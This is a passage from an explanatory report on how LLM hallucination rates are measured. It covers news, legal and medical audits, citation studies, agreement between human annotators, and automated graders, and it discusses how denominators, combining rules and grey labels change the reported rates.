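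The exam's error rates do not apply to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to a human. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model misremembers a fact.

### From an experiment to ordinary use

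An experiment can give opposite results with different graders. In *Demo*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) varied the writing style of simulated patients who asked chatbots about mental health. When the patients' questions lacked detail, one grader found that a model more often advised them to seek medical care, while another grader found that the same answers did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant. That result concerns medical advice, but hallucination counts also varied with the pairing of chatbot and grader. A researcher who changes only the prompt and uses one grader may therefore be measuring how that grader reacts to the new style of answer.

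Researchers can't use the size of an effect in one experiment to convert scores from other tests. On PhantomBench, asking about meaning instead of existence roughly doubled the average rate, but it multiplied GPT-OSS's rate on invented terms by 13 and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on invented names almost unchanged. With that much variation, researchers couldn't use the average to adjust a third model's score.

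To estimate a rate for real use, a tester would also need to know how often each condition occurs. If o3 searched the web for 80% of the biographies it wrote, the two FActScore rates would average about 9%; if it searched for half of them, about 15%. This calculation assumes that the model searches at random. The rate would be lower if the model searched mainly when the subject was obscure, and higher if it skipped the search when it was confidently wrong. OpenAI can see how often its models search and for which questions, but its two charts do not include that information.

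## Audits of AI tools in news, law and medicine

Audits come closer to ordinary use than most benchmarks do. In an audit, people from a profession give a model, or a product built on one, tasks from their own field and check what it writes. The published rates still depend on the unit scored, the denominator and the choice of questions. Auditors also count faults that general benchmarks don't, such as a missing source or a diagnosis left out of a patient's summary.

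### Assistants' answers to news questions

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest news audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

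The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added value judgements that the source didn't contain. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The headline figure, 45%, is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. These include claims that the cited page doesn't support and answers with no links, so an entirely true answer could still be among the 45%. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20% of answers.

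The appendix gives enough counts to separate these faults for each assistant. The accuracy column below leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

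Gemini did worst by far on the headline measure but had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies. When misquotations are included, that rate was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. Gemini's sourcing also raised the overall headline rate, which would have been about 34% without Gemini instead of 45%.

The trade site Journalism.co.uk reported the result under the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That is a misreading of the 45%, which also includes answers with missing links or thin context. The headline is still roughly true, because 48% of answers had a significant or minor inaccuracy. Only 17% had a significant one, so counting minor inaccuracies nearly triples the rate for the same answers and the same graders.

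The audit's misquotation rate has a different denominator, the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote. Of these, 12% had significant problems with the quote, which is about 5% of all answers. In one of the worst answers, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented quotes from a trade union and the city council. Copilot quoted least often and had the lowest misquotation rate, at 4% of its answers with quotes.

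Many of the accuracy problems were outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, this answer would not be a hallucination if it matched the model's training data. Copilot made the same mistake but also gave the date of Francis's death, so its answer contradicted itself.

The audit followed an earlier one by the BBC alone, which allows a rough comparison over six months. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The fall in accuracy problems could be chance, since the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers. The BBC had also changed the questions and switched from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants, so the comparison can't separate any improvement in the models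 from the effects of those changes.

The 2025 figures were still being cited well after developers had replaced the models behind them. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, cites the 45%, although the ChatGPT answers came from GPT-4o. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a newer news test, which found at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of responses. That rate falls between the EBU audit's 17% and 48%, but the results don't show a trend because the questions, models and severity thresholds differ. Forum AI also used AI judges calibrated against experts, rather than having people grade every answer.

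### Legal research tools and misapplied citations

In law, the best-known audit is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. They put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database before answering. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. These products have changed since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the dispute over them was largely about definitions and is still relevant.

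Magesh and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or if it cited a source that did not support its claims, which they called misgrounding. The cited case is real, but the court decided something else or a later court has overruled it. For a lawyer this can be worse than an invented case, because a quick check that the case exists won't reveal the problem.

LexisNexis, which had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", replied that it had promised that its links would lead to real documents, not that its answers would be perfect. Both sides could be right, since a tool that never invents a case can still misdescribe one. A tester who counted only invented cases would have reported a much lower rate for the same responses.

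Thomson Reuters objected to the choice of product. The first version of the study tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's practice guides and isn't meant for general research into case law. The researchers said they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool and the company had refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the revised study found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The company said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, but outsiders can't reconcile that figure with the study without seeing the company's questions and grading rules.

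Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had hallucination rates of 17%, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, whereas Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses, including refusals, to more than 60%. If the incomplete responses are left out, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI.

Newer models still misapply citations. With web search, about a third of their claims in HalluHard's law questions are hallucinated. Magesh and colleagues found a similar rate of 33% for the Westlaw tool, but the match is a coincidence because they counted whole responses, not claims.

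### Hospital summaries and difficult diagnoses

The same difference in units makes two medical audits easy to misread. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a company blog post, describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on a tool that summarises patient records at a group of seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of them. Physicians had checked the detector on only five other summaries, and agreed with it on about 97% of the claims.

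The 12% in the blog's title is the share of claims that were flagged. The average summary had about 60 claims, about seven of them flagged. Unless the flagged claims were concentrated in a few summaries, most summaries had at least one. The title's wording, "twelve percent of time", suggests that only about one summary in eight contains a hallucination.

The second audit counted whole responses. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 the written records of 67 patients with digestive symptoms and asked for possible diagnoses. They ran each case four times per model, which produced 1,876 responses. Four physicians checked the responses against the records and counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any fabricated detail, such as a symptom or test result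 that wasn't in the records.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 21.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro the highest, at 62.7%. Sonnet's rate is higher than the hospital tool's 12%, but nearly four in five of its responses contained no invented detail. Its published margin of error, 16.7% to 26.6%, is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 268 responses were independent, although they came from only 67 cases.

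In this audit, a response could contain a hallucination and still include the right diagnosis. Gemini 1.5 Pro included a correct or useful diagnosis in 53% of its responses, more than three other models that hallucinated less. Models that hallucinated more tended to be less accurate, but within a single model's responses, the correlation between inventing a detail and missing the diagnosis was at most 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yang and colleagues found that models often invented details that supported a diagnosis they had suggested.

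Medical audits also differ in how they treat refusals. The radiology experiment counted refusals on CT images as hallucinations. When a model declined a case, Yang and colleagues instead resubmitted it up to two more times.

Neither of these audits gives a hallucination rate for physicians doing the same work. Yang and colleagues had 22 gastroenterologists diagnose the cases but checked only the models' responses for invented details. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at the New York hospital system that compared AI-written summaries with physician-written ones across 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in them. A hospital that judged the summaries by how much doctors edited them would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

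### Severity and omissions

Most hallucination rates don't account for the severity of errors or for omissions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues measured both in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The work comes from Tortus, which sells software for writing up medical consultations. Clinicians compared AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and classed an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or care when left uncorrected.

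| Fault | Number found | Total | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 |

The two rates have different denominators because an omitted sentence isn't in the note. The omission rate was a little over twice the hallucination rate, but there were nine times as many omissions. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), yet major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A buyer who compared products only by their hallucination rates would overlook most of the major errors.

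In another hospital pilot, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, a model drafted documents overnight for physicians to finish. Missing information was the most frequent problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%. The hallucination rate could be reported as 2% or as at least 20%, depending on whether factual mistakes count.

Choosing a source of truth is harder for omissions than for invented details. Many of the missing items in that pilot concerned events after the model had written its draft, or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes, so the model couldn't have included them. A tester who wants to know how well the model summarises should exclude such items, but a physician who relies on the draft needs to know they are missing.

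The hospital tool in Bodanki and colleagues' preprint used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The blog post presents this as evidence that the tool ignores most of the patient's history. That may be too harsh, since hospital records are very repetitive and a good summary might need only a few notes. Checking this would require listing the facts each summary should have contained and seeing which were missing. The 11.79% hallucination rate covers only what the tool wrote, so it doesn't measure omissions.

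Vagueness falls between an omission and an error. In an early pilot by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, GPT-4o summarised 50 detailed medical notes. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 21 of the summaries contained incorrect information and all 50 contained overly general information. The failure rate is therefore 42% or 100%, depending on whether the tester counts vague statements, such as "the patient has a heart condition" when the note names the condition.

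An omission can also make an answer false. When Full Fact tested chatbots in 2026, several models gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Each answer gave a rule that was correct in part of the UK as if it applied throughout. A grader who checks only whether the rule exists would pass such an answer, but one who checks whether it is true for a reader in Scotland might fail it.

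### How the choice of questions changes the rate

The EBU and BBC took their questions from what audiences search for and did not choose them to be difficult, but the rate of significant issues still varied widely between questions. With sourcing problems excluded, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The six questions with the highest rates average 44%, and the six with the lowest average 15%. A tester who asked only one of these sets of six, instead of all 30 questions, could have reported either figure for the same assistants.

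The way the broadcasters asked the questions was less typical of ordinary use. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which most users wouldn't do. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from accessing their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, which may have improved the answers. The organisers also had to settle the questions well in advance, so the audit covered fewer fast-moving stories, on which assistants tend to do badly.

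NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, built its prompts around claims it knew to be false. Ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, compared with 18% a year earlier. The test measures how chatbots handle misinformation, so its results don't estimate how often chatbots are wrong about the news in general.

The near doubling is also due in large part to chatbots answering questions they used to decline. EBU and BBC cite another NewsGuard figure, that the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. The 18% in 2024 therefore came from only the 69% of prompts that the chatbots answered, a rate of 26% among attempted answers. That rate rose to 35%, an increase of about a third, though users still saw nearly twice as many false claims per prompt.

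Yang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They shortlisted 151 of 546 cases from Chinese medical casebooks, then removed 53 for being too easy and others because the diagnosis depended on invasive tests or the case was available online. This makes sense for testing whether a model can help with patients who puzzle their doctors. But a clinic can't use the resulting hallucination rates of 21.3% to 62.7% to estimate how often a model would invent details about an ordinary patient. Correcting for the difference would require hallucination rates on easier cases.

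### Invented references

Some studies measure hallucination as the share of a model's references that are invented. This looks simpler than judging a diagnosis or a news answer, because it only requires checking whether each reference exists. Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek to discuss conjunctivitis with 30 references. They looked up each title in the medical database PubMed and then in Google Scholar. They reported a hallucination rate of 13% for ChatGPT and 7% for DeepSeek, and concluded that DeepSeek was more reliable.

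ChatGPT and DeepSeek each invented two references, but ChatGPT supplied only 15 of the 30 requested and DeepSeek supplied all 30, which accounts for the whole difference in their rates. If both rates were calculated out of 30, they would be 7%. The samples are also far too small to rank the models, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 40% for ChatGPT and from 1% to 22% for DeepSeek.

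The numerator is uncertain too. Hasnain and colleagues define the rate as fake or inaccurate references divided by all references, but their published count for ChatGPT includes only the two fake references and leaves out other mistakes, such as incomplete author lists and wrong volume numbers. DeepSeek gave only titles, so it could not make those mistakes. Its list also contained duplicates, which count in the denominator and can lower the rate without adding a usable source.

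Even a well-measured rate of invented references would be only a minimum for the problems a reader might meet, because it leaves out real papers that don't support the claim they are cited for. In HalluHard's research questions, these were much more common than invented references. A low rate may also reflect the topic, since a model is more likely to have memorised the standard papers on a common disease than the few papers on a rare one.

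### Why reviewers can't average these results

Results from small audits can't always be combined. For their scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) searched four databases and found 2,051 records, of which 21 met their criteria. Only five of these were empirical studies, and the rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. They presented the two groups separately to avoid "inappropriate aggregation" and calculated no overall hallucination rate. Scoping reviews map the research on a topic and don't usually pool results, but pooling would have been impossible here anyway.

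The five empirical studies did not share a common measure, so their results could not be averaged. One reports that 75% of the models it tested overlooked contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a drug). Another reports that a system with document search gave better responses than a baseline model in 88.5% of cases, and a third reports a 43.8% improvement in factual accuracy. The first figure is a share of models, the second a share of comparisons and the third a relative change. Heydari and Alavi also point out that researchers define hallucination differently, which makes it hard to estimate how common it is.

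Neither Yang and colleagues' audit nor Asgari and colleagues' is among the five. Yang and colleagues' audit may be missing because its title and abstract never mention hallucination. A review that searches for that word will miss studies that measured hallucination but described it as part of something else.

### Counts without a denominator

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI had invented, usually a fictitious precedent. The database is among the most widely quoted evidence on hallucinations. It proves that the problem reaches real courts and shows what the consequences can be, but it can't be used to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

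A list of court filings with invented cases can grow while the rate of such filings falls. Suppose courts identify 100 of these filings in one year and 300 in the next. If lawyers used AI for 10,000 filings in the first year and 60,000 in the second, the rate has halved, from 1% to 0.5%. The count could also rise because judges and opposing lawyers check citations more carefully, even if lawyers file no more invented cases than before.

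The numerator is incomplete too. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the fabrication and a court mentions it, so mistakes that lawyers catch before filing never appear. A real case cited for the wrong point is also harder to spot than one that doesn't exist, so the database probably undercounts the kind of misapplied citation that Magesh and colleagues included.

User complaints have a similar weakness, although a chatbot company could at least divide them by its number of conversations. The resulting complaint rate would still depend on how many users recognise an error and report it. Journalists in the EBU and BBC audit said that checking a single answer could take several hours, and few users would do that. A model that makes obvious mistakes could therefore attract more complaints than one that makes subtle and more harmful ones.

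To measure the hallucination rate in court filings, someone would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings prepared with AI, but lawyers don't always disclose when they have used it.

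## How far human annotators agree

Most of the audits above relied on people to decide which outputs contained a hallucination, and developers test automated graders against human labels. Disagreement between people therefore limits how well anyone can measure a hallucination rate. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect in some studies to little better than chance in others.

### How people produce the labels

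A tester usually starts with written guidelines that define a hallucination and give examples. Annotators practise on sample items, then label the real ones independently. If they disagree, they discuss the item or pass it to an adjudicator. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a test set in English, Arabic and Turkish, two native speakers per language attended a 45-minute training session and received a written protocol with examples of each type of hallucination. They labelled the items separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

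Good guidelines settle many difficult cases in advance. The protocol for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a contest in detecting hallucinations, counts a wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination if the model adds that it isn't sure. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) told people labelling descriptions of pictures to mark any factual claim that they could not confirm from the picture. Without such rules, two careful annotators could disagree on these cases even if neither made a mistake.

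### Kappa and rare hallucinations

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs to which two annotators give the same label. This can be high even if they disagree about most of the hallucinations, because they may agree on a large number of obviously sound outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

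Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator flagged as many outputs as before but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table compares two invented sets of 100 outputs.

| | Hallucinations rare | Hallucinations common |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators pass | 90 | 46 |
| Both annotators flag | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first flags | 4 | 4 |
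| Only the second flags | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

When hallucinations are rare and each annotator flags only 6 of the 100 outputs, the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. Annotators can exceed that by at most 11.3 percentage points, and eight disagreements remove 8 of those points.

Some researchers therefore prefer coefficients that depend less on how common hallucinations are. Mickus and colleagues expected their three sampling methods to give different hallucination rates, so they used a version of Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, that fixes chance agreement at 50% for two labels. This version would give 0.84 for both sets in the table. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports kappa and another alternative, AC1, for agreement between a model's labels and a person's. Both were 0.82, which suggests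 that the rarity of one label was not distorting kappa. In the table's first set, AC1 would be 0.91.

The low kappa is still informative, because when one annotator in the first set flags an output, the other flags it only 2 times in 6, compared with 46 times in 50 in the second set. Both annotators in the first set would report a hallucination rate of 6%, but they would mostly be counting different outputs.

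*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found this pattern in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers checked the answers for errors in sections separated by line breaks. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.15. The same agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.7 if they had flagged half of the sections. Still, the annotators did disagree about which sections contained errors. When one flagged a section, a second also flagged it only 23% of the time, compared with about 10% if the second had flagged sections at random.

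### How the combining rule sets the rate

When annotators disagree, the tester needs a rule for combining their labels into one. Suppose three annotators each check the same 100 outputs, and 15 outputs receive one flag, 9 receive two, and 6 receive three.

| Rule | Outputs counted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator flags it | 15 + 9 + 6 | 30% |
| A majority flags it | 9 + 6 | 15% |
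| All annotators flag it | 6 | 6% |

Averaging the three annotators' individual rates would give a fourth figure, 17%. The outputs and the labels are the same in every case.

The choice of rule would matter even more in Cecil and Freedman's data. At least two annotators checked each of 1,741 sections that contained a claim. They disagreed on 402 and unanimously found an error in 6. The error rate is therefore 23% if one annotator's flag is enough and 0.3% if every annotator must agree.

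Widely used test sets combine annotators' judgements in different ways. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, describe two collections of labelled news summaries. In SummEval, a summary passes only if all three experts give it the top score for consistency, so one doubtful expert can fail it. In QAGS-C, a sentence fails if two of three experts reject it, and one failed sentence fails the whole summary. The hallucination rates are 18.4% for SummEval and 51.9% for QAGS-C. If SummEval also used a majority vote, its rate would probably be lower and the gap wider.

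In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling*, Adhikary, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) averaged their annotators' counts instead of choosing a rule. Five clinicians rated three models' summaries of 39 counselling sessions as having no, minimal or extensive hallucination. On average, they found no hallucination in 75% to 77% of each model's summaries. Their counts of such summaries differed little, with a standard deviation of about two or less.

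That small spread shows the clinicians flagged similar numbers of summaries, but not that they flagged the same ones. Each flagged about nine of the 39 for a given model. The average would be the same whether all five chose the same nine or their choices together covered all 39. A kappa for these ratings would show which case is closer to the truth.

Merging minimal and extensive hallucination also changes the comparison between models. The clinicians found extensive hallucination in 11% of Mistral's summaries and 5% of MentalBART's. When minimal hallucinations are included, both models have a rate of about 24%.

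### FaithBench and its grey labels

*FaithBench* (2024), the collection of 750 annotated summaries that Tamber and colleagues used to check Vectara's ranking, has two labels between "consistent" and "unwanted". "Benign" is for true additions, and "questionable" is for passages that one reader might call a hallucination and another might accept.

Annotators labelled individual passages, and each annotator's worst label became their label for the whole summary, so one questionable phrase kept a summary from being labelled consistent even if every other sentence was. They worked alone in the first round, then discussed their disagreements in a second. The organisers encouraged them to keep their labels if they felt confident.

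| Labels compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent against unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign against unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, and unwanted as three classes | 0.58 |

The first two rows both compare two classes, so the fall from 0.748 to 0.679 must come from the benign cases. Some annotators evidently thought an addition was harmless when others thought it was unwanted. The further fall to 0.58 is harder to interpret because a third class gives annotators another way to disagree.

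The hallucination rate also depends heavily on whether the grey labels count. By majority label, it is 53% if only unwanted cases count, 62% with the questionable ones and 73% with both grey labels. GPT-4o's rate rises from 39% to 52% and then 66% in the same steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from fourth to seventh among the ten models as the grey labels are added, so the share of its summaries with only grey cases must be larger than for the models that overtook it.

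The physicians in Yang and colleagues' audit of difficult diagnoses agreed much more often. They worked in two groups of two and reached a kappa of 0.906. The groups disagreed on 81 of the 1,876 responses (4.3%) and settled these disagreements by discussion with two more physicians. Given the final hallucination rate of 36.5%, 81 disagreements imply a kappa of about 0.91, so the published kappa almost certainly describes agreement before the discussion.

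Counting all 81 disputed responses as hallucinations, instead of none, would change the overall rate by only 4.3 points, whereas the grey labels in FaithBench change its rate by 20 points. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues asked a narrower question. A physician only had to decide whether a symptom or test result was in the record, not whether an addition was acceptable. FaithBench's annotators also probably faced harder cases, because automated detectors had often disagreed on its articles. The physicians' kappa may overstate their agreement, because it compares groups and would miss any disagreement resolved within a group.

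### Where agreement is high and where it is low

Annotators tend to agree most when they can compare a short answer with a verified one. Halluscoring's two annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic test set, subject experts labelled answers against checked references, and reviewers verified their labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, also started from reference answers but let annotators consult outside sources when the references didn't settle a claim. By contrast, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a set of answers chosen because they shared few words with the reference, and describes the set as challenging and ambiguous.

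| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Halluscoring 2026* | Answers, against verified answers and evidence | Kappa 0.94–0.98 |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Arabic answers, against checked references | Kappa 0.92 |
| Yang and colleagues | Diagnostic responses, against patient records | Kappa 0.91 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Answers, against references and outside sources | Kappa 0.81 |
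| *HalluVerse25* | Edited sentences, against the originals | Kappa 0.72–0.81 |
| *FaithBench* | Summaries, clear labels only | Alpha 0.75 |
| *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* | Answers unlike the reference | Kappa 0.46 |
| Cecil and Freedman | Sections of medical answers, with no set reference | Alpha 0.15 |

These coefficients aren't strictly comparable. Kappa tends to be higher when labels are evenly split, and Valjakka and colleagues' annotators found hallucinations in about 45% of answers, while errors were rare in Cecil and Freedman's first round. Reviewers who check an expert's label may also be more likely to agree with it than if they had labelled from scratch.

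In a forensic study, the same two raters generally agreed more when they could check against a reference. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) had two senior pathologists rate models' reports on real deaths. Across five models, kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 for the accuracy of the conclusion, which the pathologists could compare with an official finding, and from 0.50 to 0.72 for the quality of the reasoning. They weren't labelling hallucinations, but rating the quality of reasoning requires a similar judgement to checking whether a model's inference is sound.

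Agreement also falls when annotators have to identify the type of hallucination. In HalluTruthQA-4K, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its detailed type. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a model's labels with people's on records of AI agents at work. In 32 cases, both sets of labels marked a hallucination but differed on its type or location. Two qualified reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a bad inference.

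Agreeing on the exact words is harder still. Researchers often measure this agreement by overlap, the amount of text both annotators marked divided by the amount either marked. One response in Mickus and colleagues' data describes a black sheep in a photograph as grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators found a hallucination, but one marked the entire response, another marked two long passages and the third marked four short ones. Their average overlap is about 0.59. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that a team competing in a contest to locate hallucinations labelled the English validation set itself, and that its marks overlapped the official ones by only 0.43 on average. The team suspected that it had lacked the exact reference texts and followed different guidelines.

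Judging a whole response is quicker than judging each section, but it didn't improve agreement among Cecil and Freedman's annotators, whose alpha was 0.16 for responses and 0.15 for sections. It also hid errors, as most of the longer responses that annotators rated fully accurate contained at least one section with an error, according to the final labels.

### Noise or a grey zone

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or administrative mistakes, and as signal if it comes from the task itself. Better guidelines and more careful work should reduce the noise, but the signal will remain. Removing it by vote or discussion hides the fact that competent people see the case differently.

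The high kappas for answers with verified references support the first reading. So does Valjakka and colleagues' analysis of two common criteria, support from the reference answer and factual correctness. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails the first criterion but passes the second. If two annotators disagree about such an answer because they are applying different criteria, a sentence in the guidelines specifying which one to use would resolve the disagreement.

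Cecil and Freedman's study provides stronger evidence of noise, because its annotators often missed errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed disputed sections and others that a language model had flagged. A typical first-round annotator had caught only about a fifth of the errors that these reviewers upheld. Many of the missed errors were serious, since the experts identified a major error in 35% of their initial judgements, before reading anyone else's comments. The pattern also appeared in MedExpert, an older collection of medical answers, where experts upheld 78% of the errors that the model had found in a sample of sections with no marked error.

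These results may overstate how much the annotators missed. Adjudicators saw the earlier comments before making their final decisions, and sometimes counted faults that the first-round instructions left out, such as missing information. Atasoy and colleagues' work has a similar weakness. Two of the researchers re-judged summaries where the original label and two language models didn't all agree. This raised the hallucination rate from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C. But the two researchers had read the models' reasons and were applying their own definitions of hallucination, so the original experts may not have been wrong in every case.

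The case for a grey zone depends on annotators still disagreeing after careful work. FaithBench included a round of discussion, yet agreement was much lower when benign and questionable cases were included in the comparison. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Most of these sections were already in dispute, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they can't separate slips, such as clicking the wrong button, from true disagreement.

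Similar disagreement is common in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, which is close to checking a summary against its source. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites ChaosNLI, a dataset with labels from many annotators, as evidence that labels vary widely on this task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between model responses. That figure probably doesn't apply to hallucinations, because preferences are more subjective than judgements about whether a patient's record contains a test result.

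*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of labelling in general, found that annotators were about nine times as likely to mislabel ambiguous items as other items. The researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns, so this result is partly circular. A second analysis, which compared annotators' labels with their later assessments, attributed disagreement mainly to stable differences between people. If hallucination annotators also differ in how strict they are, labelling more outputs won't make them agree more, and the measured rate will depend on which annotators the tester recruits.

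Researchers can test whether annotators disagree on an item because someone made a mistake or because the item is ambiguous. *EVADE* (2025) describes VariErr NLI, a dataset whose annotators explained their labels and then judged in a second round whether each explanation supported its label. A label whose explanation fails this check is probably a mistake. If explanations for two different labels both pass, the item is probably ambiguous. Hallucination testers could do the same with their disputed cases, though it would take another round of work.

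The two kinds of disagreement need different treatment. A majority vote works badly when annotators overlook errors. If three annotators each catch 20% of errors independently, together they will catch 49%, but a majority will catch only 10%. In practice they would tend to miss the same subtle errors, so the 49% is optimistic. It makes more sense to collect every flag and have someone check each one, since a flag raised by only one annotator may be correct.

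A tester can report truly ambiguous cases separately, much as epidemiologists grade doubtful cases by certainty. Checking these cases again won't settle them, and a vote would turn each into a yes or no that another group of annotators might reverse. For FaithBench, separate reporting would mean listing 53% of summaries as containing unwanted hallucinations, another 9% as questionable and 11% as benign.

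## Automated graders: their errors and how to correct for them

Few testers can pay people to check thousands of outputs, so most published hallucination rates come from a language model's judgments. Such a grader can miss a hallucination or flag a sound output. Its sensitivity is the share of true hallucinations it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs it leaves unflagged. Testers estimate both by having people label a sample of the same outputs.

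### How well graders match people

Graders, like human annotators, do best when they can compare a short answer with a verified one. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had also graded. Kappa was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. The grader agreed with the first person about as well on Gemini's answers as on GPT-4o's, so it showed no sign of favouring its own. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples.

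A grader that usually agrees with human labels can still make one type of error much more often than the other. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) checked GPT-5-mini against human labels for 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 95.3% of the time. It missed under 1% of the wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. The table compares it with the grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which checked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and the one in *Beyond Final Answers*, which checked records of AI agents at work. Some of the table's figures are calculated from those reported in the studies.

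| Study | Agreement with people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate by people | Error rate by grader |
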